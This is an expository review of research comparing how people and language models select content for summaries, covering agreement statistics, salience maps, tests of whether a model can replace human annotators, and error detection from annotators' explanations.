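Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes. Of the 256 factoids in the Fortuyn summaries, 87 were not in the source report. A few of these were true, such as the statement that the suspect had said nothing, and others were false, such as the statement that the arrest took place at the scene. Some writers had misread the report, and others had added their own knowledge or opinions. So about a third of the factoids don't reflect choices about what to include from the report.

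Differences between readers are harder to see, because a general summary has no stated reader and each writer can imagine a different one. In the Kuwait study, some human summaries with very low scores were especially short, and others took an unusual angle on the story, which may be what some readers want.

The comparison between students and researchers shows how hard it is to tell whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because they read differently. Sets of ten summaries by researchers gave more consistent rankings (0.74) than sets of ten by students (0.55 to 0.63). The researchers may have made fewer mistakes, since they were more experienced and had better English. But they may also have been more alike as readers, in which case a more varied group of equally careful people would have agreed less.

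When one person makes different selections on two occasions, as Resnick's subjects did, the natural explanation is that they were choosing freely between equally good selections, but a lapse of attention on either occasion would have had the same effect.

Each of these causes can produce the same agreement figure, so the figure alone can't be used to tell them apart. Suppose that a large group summarizes the invented drug trial. Half keep the result, the patients and the side effects (ABC), while the other half replace the side effects with the study design (ABD). Kappa is 1 for two people who match and 0.33 for two who don't, so the average over all pairs is about 0.67. The average would be the same if half the group were doctors and half were researchers. It would also be the same if everyone were writing for the same reader, thought C and D equally useful, and chose between them at random.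 A third possibility is that everyone meant to include the side effects, but half overlooked the paragraph describing them.

Follow-up tests would tell these groups apart. If everyone repeated the task, the doctors and researchers would make the same selections again, while the coin-tossers would match their earlier choice only half the time. If someone pointed out the paragraph on side effects, the people who had overlooked it would want to change their summaries, but the coin-tossers would not mind either way. The factoid and GUM studies analysed finished summaries and did not have people summarize a text again or explain what they had left out.

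## Where language models' choices differ from people's

People choose such different things from a text that a model is bound to differ from almost any one person. A difference is more informative if it is consistent across many texts, or if many models make the same choice and people don't. Researchers have reported several such differences, but there is often little evidence that the people's choices were better.

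### What models keep when space runs out

The most detailed study of models' priorities is *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, in which Trienes and colleagues tested 13 models from 2023 and 2024, the newest being GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The texts were 200 abstracts of medical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The method has four steps:

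1. The models summarize each document at five lengths, from 10 to 200 words.
2. GPT-4o reads a sample of the summaries and writes questions that most documents of that kind would answer, such as what condition a trial treats. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 21 questions for trials and between 10 and 14 for each of the other kinds of text.
3. Llama 3.1 8B answers each question from the full document and splits the answer into separate claims.
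4. Another model checks which of these claims each summary supports. If the full answer about side effects contains four claims and a 50-word summary supports one, the question scores 0.25 at 50 words.

Averaging the scores over all documents that answer a question gives a table with a row for each question and a column for each length. Trienes and colleagues call this table a *content salience map*. A question that still scores well at 10 words has high observed salience.

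The models also kept content that is uncommon in a genre. Only 26 percent of the trial abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts represented these effects fairly consistently.

Each model also made similar choices when it summarized the same document five times. Krippendorff's alpha for the claims it included was about 0.80 for trials and 0.75 for the other texts. Resnick's subjects in 1961 were much worse at repeating their own selections, but the comparison is loose because the researchers had set the models to vary little between attempts. Trienes and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 between attempts in the scores for whole questions. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because summaries made of randomly chosen sentences reached 0.92. Averaging over a hundred or more documents removes most of the variation, whatever the method.

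Different models also make similar choices. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the newest from 2025, on news stories, chat conversations and French call-centre dialogues. They had each model summarise each text ten times, then ranked words by how many of the summaries contained them. The rankings were similar across models but far from those of three older methods, which rely on word counts, the opening words of the text, or links between words.

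Zhou and colleagues found that models from the same family were especially alike, most clearly for news, while Trienes and colleagues found no consistent effect. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhou and colleagues counted words, so two models that state the same fact in different words look less alike than they are. Models from one family may share habits of wording as well as priorities.

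### How well the priorities match people's

To compare the models with people, Trienes and colleagues recruited 18 experts: three physicians for the trials, and five researchers or students for each of the other kinds of text. Both the experts and the models rated each question's importance from 1 to 5. The next table gives rank correlations. The range for summaries covers the models the paper lists individually, and the last column shows how well summaries made of random sentences match the experts' ratings.

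| Texts | Experts with one another | GPT-4o's ratings with experts | Models' summaries with experts | Random summaries with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Medical trials | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Computational linguistics | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.23 to 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.11 |

Trienes and colleagues conclude that models match human views of salience only weakly. Averaged over all texts and models, the correlation with the experts was 0.32 for the models' ratings and 0.24 for their summaries. Both averages were lowest for computational linguistics (0.24 for ratings and 0.21 for summaries) and highest for meetings (0.45 and 0.31). The 0.31 seems too low given the individual scores of 0.51 to 0.59 for meetings, and it may include random summaries and other simple baselines.

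A model can't closely match five astrophysicists who hardly agree with each other, which limits how high these figures could be. Few people summarize just the discussion section of a paper, so the experts may have had no settled view of what such a summary should contain. In all four fields, GPT-4o's ratings were closer to the experts' than the experts' were to one another. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o had better judgment than the experts, because someone who gives conventional answers can agree fairly well with each member of a group whose opinions are scattered.

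GPT-4o's summaries were further from the experts' views than its ratings were. For trials, the correlation with the physicians fell from 0.56 for ratings to 0.24 for summaries. Across the fields tested, GPT-4o's ratings and summaries correlated with each other at only about 0.5. For example, all three physicians gave a 5 to the question of which statistically significant results a trial reports. The model rated the question 4.0, but the question's observed salience in the model's summaries, converted to the same scale, was 2.5. TheCONTRAST was reversed for a trial's implications, which had an observed salience of 4.6 but an average rating of 2.0 from the physicians. One physician wrote that drawing conclusions was the reader's job.

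It is unclear whether the summaries kept the wrong things, because the physicians rated each type of question only once for all trials, after seeing a single example answer. One rating for side effects covered both trials that reported mild headaches and trials in which patients died. The scoring also penalizes questions with long answers. If the full answer about statistics contains a dozen claims, a summary that gives only the most important figure scores about 0.08, even though a physician might be satisfied with it.

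For trials, summaries made of random sentences matched the physicians' ratings about as well as the models' summaries did, even though random sentences cannot reflect any judgment about importance. A correlation of this size over 21 questions is therefore weak evidence about the models' priorities. Part of the problem may be that the correlations use 200-word summaries, while the average trial abstract had only 290 words, which left little to cut. But the researchers got similar results for trials with shorter summaries.

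The experts also did not write any summaries, so the researchers do not treat the ratings as a gold standard. If a model's ratings differ from what it keeps in its summaries, a physician's might too. A fairer test would compare the models' summaries with summaries the physicians wrote under the same word limits.

Zhou and colleagues used human summaries by checking which words appeared in the reference for each text. On a map that places similar rankings close together, the human references lie between the language models and the older methods. This doesn't show that people's priorities are a blend of the two. The news references were the CNN and Daily Mail bullet points, which human raters had judged poor. A word is also either in a reference or not, while a model's ten summaries give it a graded score, so the rankings would differ somewhat even if people and models had the same priorities.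 A ranking that is about equally unlike all the others also tends to land near the middle of such a map.

### Newer models and other human standards

A test of newer models found a much closer match. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) used 120 web pages, each highlighted by at least 12 people for their own purposes. The authors work at Glasp, which runs a highlighting service. They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 rank each page's sentences by importance, and kept the top 20 percent.

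Readers tend to highlight early sentences and long ones, so the researchers compared each popular sentence with less popular ones of similar length and position on the same page. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4 percent of the popular sentences and 19.9 percent of the others. The researchers also scored individual readers the same way against the rest of the crowd. A typical reader did about as well as GPT-5.4 and slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. A word-counting method from 1958 favored popular sentences a little under half as strongly as GPT-5.4 did.

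Nakayashiki and Watanabe regard the apparent conflict with the earlier study as unresolved. The models are newer, and people who highlight pages for themselves are doing a different task from experts who rate questions. The way the task is posed probably matters too, since ranking sentences requires a direct judgment of importance, and GPT-4o also came closest to the experts when it gave direct ratings. Rewording the request changed the highlighting results by a factor of two.

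In the study by Liu and colleagues, models also seem better at judging content than at selecting it. Human summaries beat those of five leading models, and when those models acted as judges, they too rated the human summaries as more informative. How far models fall short also depends on how much work went into the human summaries. In *Beyond Transcripts* (2026), the best models' summaries of recorded conversations were more informative than people's first drafts. After several rounds of editing by other people, the human summaries were about as informative as the models'.

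### How much is worth including

A word limit forces people and models to leave out roughly the same amount. Without a limit, they can also disagree about how much is worth including. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied a task without a limit in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. Three people and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 3,969 pairs of a fact about a user and a new request, deciding whether the fact should affect the answer.

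Average agreement (kappa) was 0.43 between two people, 0.60 between two models, and 0.30 between a person and a model. Each person marked about 20 percent of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40 to 60 percent. In one example, a small model judged a user's creativity relevant to a simple factual question because the answer could connect to creative processes.

The difference in how many facts people and models mark could explain much of the low agreement. If a person marks 20 percent of the facts and a model marks 50 percent, they disagree about at least 30 percent, even if the model marks everything the person does. Kappa then can't exceed 0.4. Two judges could therefore rank the facts similarly but have a kappa of 0.30 because they set different cut-offs.

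Results from legal search also fit this explanation. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) found that three models consistently rated Brazilian legal documents as more relevant to a query than four experts did, with kappas of 0.32 to 0.53. But the models' ratings often put 15 search systems in almost the same order as the experts' ratings did. The orders matched better on measures that reward a system for putting relevant documents near the top than on measures that only count them.

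Zhang, Liu and August found that rewording the instructions barely helped, so they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the majority judgments of the three people. Before training, the majority considered 27 percent of the facts the model selected relevant. Training raised this to 61 percent but reduced the share of relevant facts that the model selected from 94 percent to 67 percent. These figures imply that the model went from selecting about 63 percent of all facts to about 20 percent, close to the share people selected.

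The training shows that a model can learn where these three people set the cut-off, but not that the cut-off is right. The researchers tried out seven people, removed two whose answers were unusual, and then chose three who agreed with one another moderately well. A less carefully chosen group might have varied more. The three were also judging what would help users they didn't know, who might have disagreed with them.

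The study offers some indirect evidence for being selective about which facts to use. Even when models used only the facts that the majority considered relevant, the three people rated 54.6 percent of the personalized answers no better than generic ones. Adding less relevant facts seems unlikely to have helped, but the study didn't test answers based on the models' longer lists.

### Which kinds of content models favor

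Language models and people sometimes differ in the type of content they emphasize. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, emphasized the ends of novels more than Wikipedia's plot summaries did. In other texts, the differences affect which parts of an argument a reader sees.

*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2026) examines summaries of 1,049 court opinions. Annotators had labelled the sentences that state a legal issue, a reason for the decision or a conclusion. These sentences make up less than 8 percent of the opinions but about two thirds of the expert-written summaries. Elaraby and Litman split the important arguments into separate facts and used a language model to check whether each summary included them.

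Elaraby and Litman tested eight fairly small open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. The best covered about 72 percent of the important content, compared with 98 percent for the expert summaries. Omissions were much more common than misstatements. The best model left out 28 percent of the facts and got 3 percent wrong. They also calculated a bias score for each type of argument that accounts for how common the type is. Six of the eight models did best on conclusions, and the two smallest did best on reasons.

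The 98 percent should be interpreted with caution because the important arguments appear to be those in the expert summaries, so a second lawyer's summary would probably score lower too. The same paper includes a test with a more independent standard, using 40 computer graphics articles in which annotators had rated each sentence's relevance to a summary. In that test, the human summaries covered 84 percent of the most relevant arguments and the best model's summaries covered 80 percent. When a different model checked the facts, the gap was less than one percentage point. The models had an advantage, however, because their target length was that of the longest human summary.

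Whether keeping the conclusion and dropping the reasons is an error depends on the reader. Someone involved in the case may mainly want to know who won, but a lawyer considering citing it needs to know why. The models' instructions didn't specify a reader, so the omissions show that these summaries would serve the lawyer badly, but they don't show that the models misjudged a purpose they had been given.

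When a model answers a contested political question, it has no source text to select from, so it chooses which arguments to raise. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) put 28 questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The researchers compared the answers with a professional debater's list of 243 arguments for and against.

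One measure, *priority*, resembles observed salience. An argument gets more weight if a model keeps asserting it as the word limit falls from 200 to 50. The *tilt* is positive if a model gives more weight to libertarian arguments than to authoritarian ones, or to left-wing arguments than to right-wing ones. The list has 89 libertarian and 83 authoritarian arguments, and 41 left-wing and 36 right-wing ones. A model that treated every argument alike would therefore have a tilt of +0.040 on social questions and +0.063 on economic ones.

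The models leaned libertarian on social questions (an average tilt of +0.30) and left on economic ones (+0.18), even after allowing for the list. They also gave libertarian and left arguments more space and tended to put them first. Grok 4 was a partial exception, as it was slightly below the baseline on economic questions on a simpler measure of how often it asserted each argument.

The baseline corrects for the number of arguments on each side but not for their quality. The capital punishment list includes both the claim that the death penalty wastes resources and the claim that it saves the state money. These can hardly both be true, so a well-informed answer shouldn't give them equal weight. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan say they measured emphasis, not whether the arguments were sound. They also had no answers written by people. Their results therefore show how the models depart from an evenly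 weighted list, but people answering the same questions might depart from it too.

### What agreement between models shows

The models in these studies often agreed with one another. They agreed more than people did on which facts about a user were relevant, and all eight models leaned the same way on social questions. In the highlighting study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 chose many of the same sentences. Their overlap was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for random selections of the same size.

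Agreement is good evidence when judges reach their answers independently. Suppose five judges are each right 70 percent of the time about which of two facts a doctor needs more. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time, no better than a single judge. The summarizing programs of 1961 were close to the second case because they all used the same method.

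*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests several reasons why models from different companies might make similar mistakes, including overlapping training text and similar training on human feedback. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. Some of that correlation is automatic, because every model's error is calculated from the same outcome. For example, three models that always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias.

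*Cultural Authenticity* (2026) is closer to content selection. It compared the weight that Gemini, GPT and Claude gave to 11 aspects of culture in nine countries with the priorities of people there. The models' errors correlated at about 0.97. Part of this correlation is automatic too, but such a high figure suggests that the models differed much less from one another than from the people. Because the question was what people in each country care about, their answers were the right standard, and the models' agreement with one another did not make them accurate.

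In other cases, models agree because the choice is good. All five people and both models in the invented drug trial kept the main result, and nobody would attribute that to a shared bias. If every model also kept the study design and dropped the side effects, the agreement alone would not show whether they did so because it serves readers or because similar training gave them the same habit. Agreement among people is ambiguous in the same way, since they may have learned the same conventions about what belongs in a summary.

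## Checking whether a model falls outside the range of human choices

A model's agreement with people means little unless we know how well a person would score on the same task. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual people also disagree with the majority, so even a person would not score perfectly. The highest possible score depends on the task.

### The ceiling on agreement

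Suppose several people rate the importance of the same content units. Each rating is the sum of a component everyone shares and the rater's own deviation from it. If the deviations are independent, the correlation between two people's ratings, r, equals the shared component's portion of the variance. This portion is the *reliability* in classical test theory, on which Chew and colleagues build.

A perfect model, in this sense, reports the common component exactly. Let C be the variance of the common component and V the variance of one person's deviations. The model's correlation with one person is then

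C / √(C × (C + V)) = √(C / (C + V)) = √r

The correlation between the model and a person stays below 1 because the person has individual deviations, although the model has none. The correlation between two people is even lower because both deviate.

The experts' correlation (r) was 0.60 for meetings, which gives a ceiling (√r) of about 0.77. For astrophysics it was 0.16, which gives a ceiling of 0.40. A score of 0.40 is therefore the most a model can reach in astrophysics, but only about half the ceiling for meetings. A score between r and √r means the model follows the common component more closely than a typical person does. GPT-4o scored in this range for three of the four kinds of text.

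The formula assumes that everyone reflects the common component equally well and that each person's deviations are unrelated to other people's or the model's. It is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations. GPT-4o's 0.44 for astrophysics is slightly above the estimated limit, which suggests that five experts and a short list of questions are too little data to estimate the limit precisely. The limit also applies only when the model is compared with individuals. Averaging five people's ratings cancels some of their deviations, and with an r of 0.16 that would raise the limit from 0.40 to 0.70.

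The assumption of a single common component can fail badly. If a large group is split evenly into two camps that agree perfectly within themselves and are uncorrelated with each other, the average correlation between two people is about 0.5, so the ceiling is 0.71. A model that exactly matches one camp scores 1 with half the people and 0 with the rest, an average of 0.5. Only a compromise between the camps, which nobody in the group holds, reaches 0.71.

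### Comparing the model with one person at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three people, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The steps are:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate how well that person agrees with the others, and how well the model agrees with those same others. For categories, the score is the share of the others who gave the same answer. For numerical ratings, it is minus the root-mean-square difference from their ratings. For texts, it is the average similarity to theirs.
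2. Find ρ(model), the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as the person, and ρ(person), the share on which the person scores at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the person's advantage, d = ρ(person) − ρ(model), is smaller than a margin, ε. The test statistic is t = (d − ε) / (s / √n), where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single items. If t is far enough below zero, the model wins against that person.
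4. Repeat this for all m people, then correct for the chance of lucky wins. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one, at position i, that is no greater than (i/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). That result and all those before it count as wins. This is the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which keeps the expected share of false wins at or below 5 percent.
5. Divide the number of wins by m to get the winning rate, ω. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

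Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing models by their average ρ(model) over all the people, because ω doesn't measure how large each win was.

The margin accounts for models being cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With a margin of 0.2, a model can pass even if it matches or beats an expert on 70 percent of items while the expert matches or beats the model on 85 percent. In their experiments, almost every model failed on every dataset with a margin below 0.05, and almost every model passed with one above 0.3. Low cost is a reason to use a model but not evidence that its selections are valid, so a check for errors should use a margin close to zero.

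### The drug trial, worked through

For the invented drug trial, the agreement score can be the *overlap* between two selections, which is the number of units they share divided by three. The average overlap between pairs of the five people is 0.67. Model 1, which chose ABD, has an average overlap of 0.73 with the five people, and model 2, which chose ADF, has 0.47. Because the people differ, no selection could score above 0.80, which is the score for ABC.

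The next table leaves out each person in turn and shows the average overlap with the other four.

| Person left out | Selection | Person | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Family doctor | A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Researcher | A, B, D | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Researcher | A, C, D | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Journalist | A, B, E | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

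Model 1 ties with three people and beats two, while model 2 loses to all five. This is only one text, and the t-test needs at least 30 texts, but if the same pattern held across many trial reports, model 2 would be clearly outside this panel's range.

Now suppose two pharmacologists join the panel. They already know the drug's side effects and want to know how it works and how the trial was designed, so both choose ADF. Model 2's selection has not changed, but it now beats both doctors and the journalist, ties with the second researcher and the pharmacologists, and loses only to the researcher who chose ABD.

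So the first result showed only that ADF was an unusual choice for that panel. Whether pharmacologists belong on the panel depends on who the summary is for.

### Results on ratings of summaries

None of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used contains people's selections from a text. The closest is SummEval, in which three experts rated 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four aspects. The six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated the same summaries. A model that passes the test on SummEval has judged finished summaries much as the experts did, but it might not choose the same content itself.

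With a margin of 0.2 and no examples in the prompt, no model passed on the four aspects combined. On separate aspects, five models passed for coherence, three for relevance, one for consistency with the source and none for fluency. Relevance is the closest of these to content selection. On relevance, GPT-4o lost to all three experts and Llama 3.1 beat all three, yet the two models' ratings correlated with the experts' about equally well (0.37 and 0.38). GPT-4o was just harsher, giving 90 percent of the summaries a 2 or 3, while the experts gave 66 percent a 4 or 5. When the researchers put four rated examples in the prompt, two of the models passed on average across repeated samples. So some of the failures came from how the models used the scale rather than from which summaries they judged better.

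The procedure also needs the same people to judge many of the same items. This is often impossible, because crowd workers may do only a few items each, and many datasets do not record who gave which answer. Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test for such data. It compares panels instead of individuals:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and draw three people's answers for each item.
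2. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three answers with the model's.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel (Rh) and the mixed panel (Rm).
4. Calculate Rm − Rh + ε. For panels of three, the margin ε is 0.1 × (1 − Rh), which lets disagreement grow by a tenth.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95 percent of the repetitions.

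For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's may fall to 0.56. In simulations with 200 items and known correct answers, models more accurate than the people passed 98 percent of the time, and less accurate models passed about 1 percent of the time.

Omar and colleagues ran both tests on SummEval with 11 models, choosing the best prompt for each. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed the AltRA-Test. Those two and four others, including the much smaller Qwen3-8B, passed the older test with a margin of 0.1. Across nine datasets, the two tests had the same outcome in 68 of 94 cases. SummEval has no correct answers to check the outcomes against, so if an evaluator reports only one test, the result may depend on which test they chose.

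Passing the test also means little if people hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when their alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed 6 to 12 percent of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62 to 92 percent of the time when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The annotators who compared news summaries by freelance writers and GPT-3 had an alpha of 0.07, far too low for a pass to count in a model's favour.

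### How a model can pass and still be wrong

Both tests reward agreement with the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model under their test gives the majority answer for categories and the average for numerical ratings. Such a model does at least as well as every person on every item. In the drug trial, a model that chose ABC would tie with the doctors and beat everyone else, but it would never tell the journalist where the trial's funding came from.

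Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test for studies meant to preserve variation. A model fails if it makes the panel much less or much more consistent. The stricter test needs a lot of data. In simulations, models exactly as accurate as the people passed only 36 percent of the time with 200 items and 52 percent with 300.

The majority may also be mostly one kind of reader. When Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group with different correct answers, a model that followed the small group rarely passed if the large group dominated the panel, even if the model made fewer slips than the people did. They suggest running the test separately for each group. On a set of 350 conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among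 Latinx raters, and one of them failed in two more groups. The pooled test did not reveal these failures, though with 13 tests, a few narrow failures could be due to chance.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with people. If all five people overlooked a death in the drug trial, a model that reported it would score lower than one that also overlooked it. Omar and colleagues simulated a milder case, in which people who made a mistake chose the same wrong answer at least half the time. Models more accurate than the people always passed if they shared the people's bias, but passed only 91 percent of the time if they did not.

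Averages can also hide rare but serious omissions. For example, a set of 100 trial reports might include four that mention a death. Three people always include the deaths in their summaries, and a model never does, but its summaries otherwise match theirs. If the test scores only whether each summary mentions a death, the model ties with every person on 96 reports and loses on four, so d is 0.04. With a margin of 0.1, t is about −3.0, and the model still wins against all three people.

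Something similar happened on SummEval, where the experts gave 89 percent of the summaries the top score for consistency with the source. Mistral 7B gave 97 percent the top score and beat all three experts, although its ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.10. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.62, but it lost to all three.

Calderon and colleagues propose a correction that gives an item more weight if its majority answer is rare. In the example of the deaths, the four reports would count as much as the other 96 combined. ρ(model) would fall from 0.96 to 0.50, and the model would fail. But the weights depend on rarity, not seriousness, so a rarely mentioned funding source would get the same extra weight as a death.

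For subjective tasks, they suggest three ways to protect minority opinions. Evaluators can give more weight to items that only one person flagged, to people who are more sensitive to the issue or come from a minority group, or to certain answers in the agreement score. In the drug trial, if the summary is for patients, evaluators could apply the third method by counting side effects double in the overlap. Model 1 would then lose to both doctors instead of tying with them. Someone still has to decide in advance which people or units deserve the extra weight, and the test cannot check that decision.

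### Splitting disagreement into its sources

A panel's range is more useful if we know what produced it. Chew and colleagues estimate how much of the disagreement among people comes from the items, from the people, and from particular combinations. They used the VariErr NLI data, in which four people labelled pairs of sentences and later judged one another's explained labels. Their statistical model is

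log-odds of approval = average + item + labeller + judge + labeller–judge pair

The odds of approval are the chance that a judge accepts a label divided by the chance that the judge rejects it. Each term after the average varies from case to case, and its variance shows how much it matters. If most of the variance comes from the item term, some items are hard for everyone, which fits the view that each item has a single correct label. If most of it comes from the terms for people and pairs, the disagreement follows stable differences between people, which fits the view that the correct label can vary from person to person.

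The variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that these data fit individual truths better than a single one. The evidence is mixed, because the item variance was nearly as large as the judge variance. The large judge variance may also mean only that some people approve labels more readily than others, not that they read the sentences differently. The pair variance is the best sign of distinct readings, but the 16 pairs include each person judging their own labels, so some of it may come from people favouring their own labels. Four people are also too few to estimate these variances well.

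The definition of error affects the result too. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the variance was 0.55 for items and 0.09 for annotators. When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected, it was almost zero for items and 1.41 for annotators. On ambiguous items, annotators had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but about a third lower odds of rejecting their own label. The ninefold figure is partly a product of the method, since the researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous items. The lower odds of self-rejection suggest that people stood by their own readings of those items.

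A simpler version of the calculation works for the drug trial. Scoring each unit 1 if a person kept it and 0 if they left it out gives 30 numbers for five people and six units. Differences between units account for 47 percent of the variation (measured by squared deviations from the average), since everyone kept A and nobody kept F. Differences between people account for none of it, because everyone kept exactly three units. The other 53 percent comes from different people keeping different units.

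That 53 percent may mix stable preferences with free choices, and only repeated selections could separate the two. Even a stable pattern would not prove that both sides are right. As Chew and colleagues note, two people may agree consistently because they share a rule of thumb, and a split between two groups may reflect a difference in expertise.

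## Checking what a model's choice rests on

A model can make the same selection as a doctor for reasons unrelated to what doctors need, and it can differ from every doctor for a good reason. Measuring agreement can't detect either case, because it compares only the selections. We can learn more by examining the reasons behind a selection, or by changing the text or the reader and checking whether the selection changes when it should.

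### Reasons that people later reject

The annotators in the VariErr study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave 1,933 explanations for their labels. When they later judged these explanations, they made 7,732 judgments independently and did not have to reach a consensus. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation. By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, or 14.7 percent. (A label that several people gave to the same pair of sentences counts once.)

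In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked a contradiction because the text gave 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but later rejected this explanation. That seems right, since a minimum of 5 or 6 cents doesn't rule out a price of $5. But two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, and a majority vote would have kept the label.

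Overall, the annotators were stricter with one another than with themselves. If at least two of the other three annotators had needed to accept an explanation for each label, 236 labels would have failed instead of 129. Letting people judge their own reasons protects unusual views, but it misses mistakes they never notice. Someone may also give up a sound explanation after seeing that everyone else chose a different label.

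Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well other methods could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. A ranking's average precision is higher when more of the errors are near the top.

| Basis of the ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| A small model's confidence in each label during training | 22.8 | 23.7 |
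| GPT-4's judgment of the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| How few of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 32.5 | 35 |
| How few of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| How few approvals the explanations got from other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

When GPT-4 or one of the human rankings put a correct label among the top 100 suspected errors, the label usually belonged to a pair of sentences with more than one correct label. These methods had trouble telling a mistake from a legitimate minority view, which is also the main weakness of agreement tests.

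Counting the annotators who chose a label worked well partly because the study treats a label as an error only when everyone who chose it changes their mind. A label chosen by all four annotators therefore becomes an error only if all four change their minds, whereas one person is enough for a label that only they chose.

Newer models may do better than GPT-4. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) has language models write and validate the explanations. This saves human work, but the check no longer shows whether the people who chose a label would stand by it. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses VariErr to generate explanations that fit each annotator's way of reasoning, which treats the differences between annotators as worth preserving.

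The VariErr procedure could be adapted to summaries with two changes. First, the judges would need to be told the summary's intended reader and purpose, since otherwise a reason like "readers may want to know who paid for the trial" would always make sense. Second, each reason would have to be comparative, because space in a summary is limited. For example, a reason for including side effects would have to explain why they matter more to a family doctor than the study design they displaced.

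People and models would write such reasons for the invented drug trial. A month later, the people would judge all the reasons without knowing who wrote which. Someone who had left out the side effects because "none were serious" would presumably withdraw that reason after noticing that a patient had died. If the judges rejected model 2's reasons for keeping F (how the drug works), that would be evidence that F was a poor choice for a family doctor.

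### Good reasons that did not decide the choice

A reason can be good without being the real cause of a choice. Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected explanations together with the labels because explanations written afterwards may not reflect people's original thinking. Models' explanations can be incomplete even when given with the choice. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original piece of machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. They often chose the original when the two appeared in one order but not in the other.

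A separate model then checked the explanations that came with the correct choices in these cases. In its explanations, Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw 92 percent of the time, even though the order of the options affected its choices especially visibly. The flaw can't have been the whole cause of the correct choices, because it was also there when the model chose the wrong version. Perhaps the order affected whether the model noticed the flaw, in which case its explanation was true but incomplete.

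A model's stated priorities can also differ from its selections, as GPT-4o's ratings differed from its summaries. Judging a model's reasons can therefore show that a selection is defensible, but not that the same reasons will guide the next one. Changing the input is a more direct way to find out what a selection depends on.

### Changing the order of the sources

When a model summarizes several separate articles, their order in the input usually has nothing to do with their importance. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. One article in each set supported abortion rights, one opposed them and one was neutral. Ma instructed the model to represent all sides fairly and had it summarize each set in all six possible orders.

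Ma measured how close each summary was in meaning to each article. Whatever side an article took, the summary was slightly closer to it when it came first. Closeness did not differ reliably between the second and third positions. Position explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in the scores, and it had no reliable effect on measures of shared wording and factual support. The first article seems to have had a small advantage, but we can't tell from a similarity score which facts were included or left out as a result.

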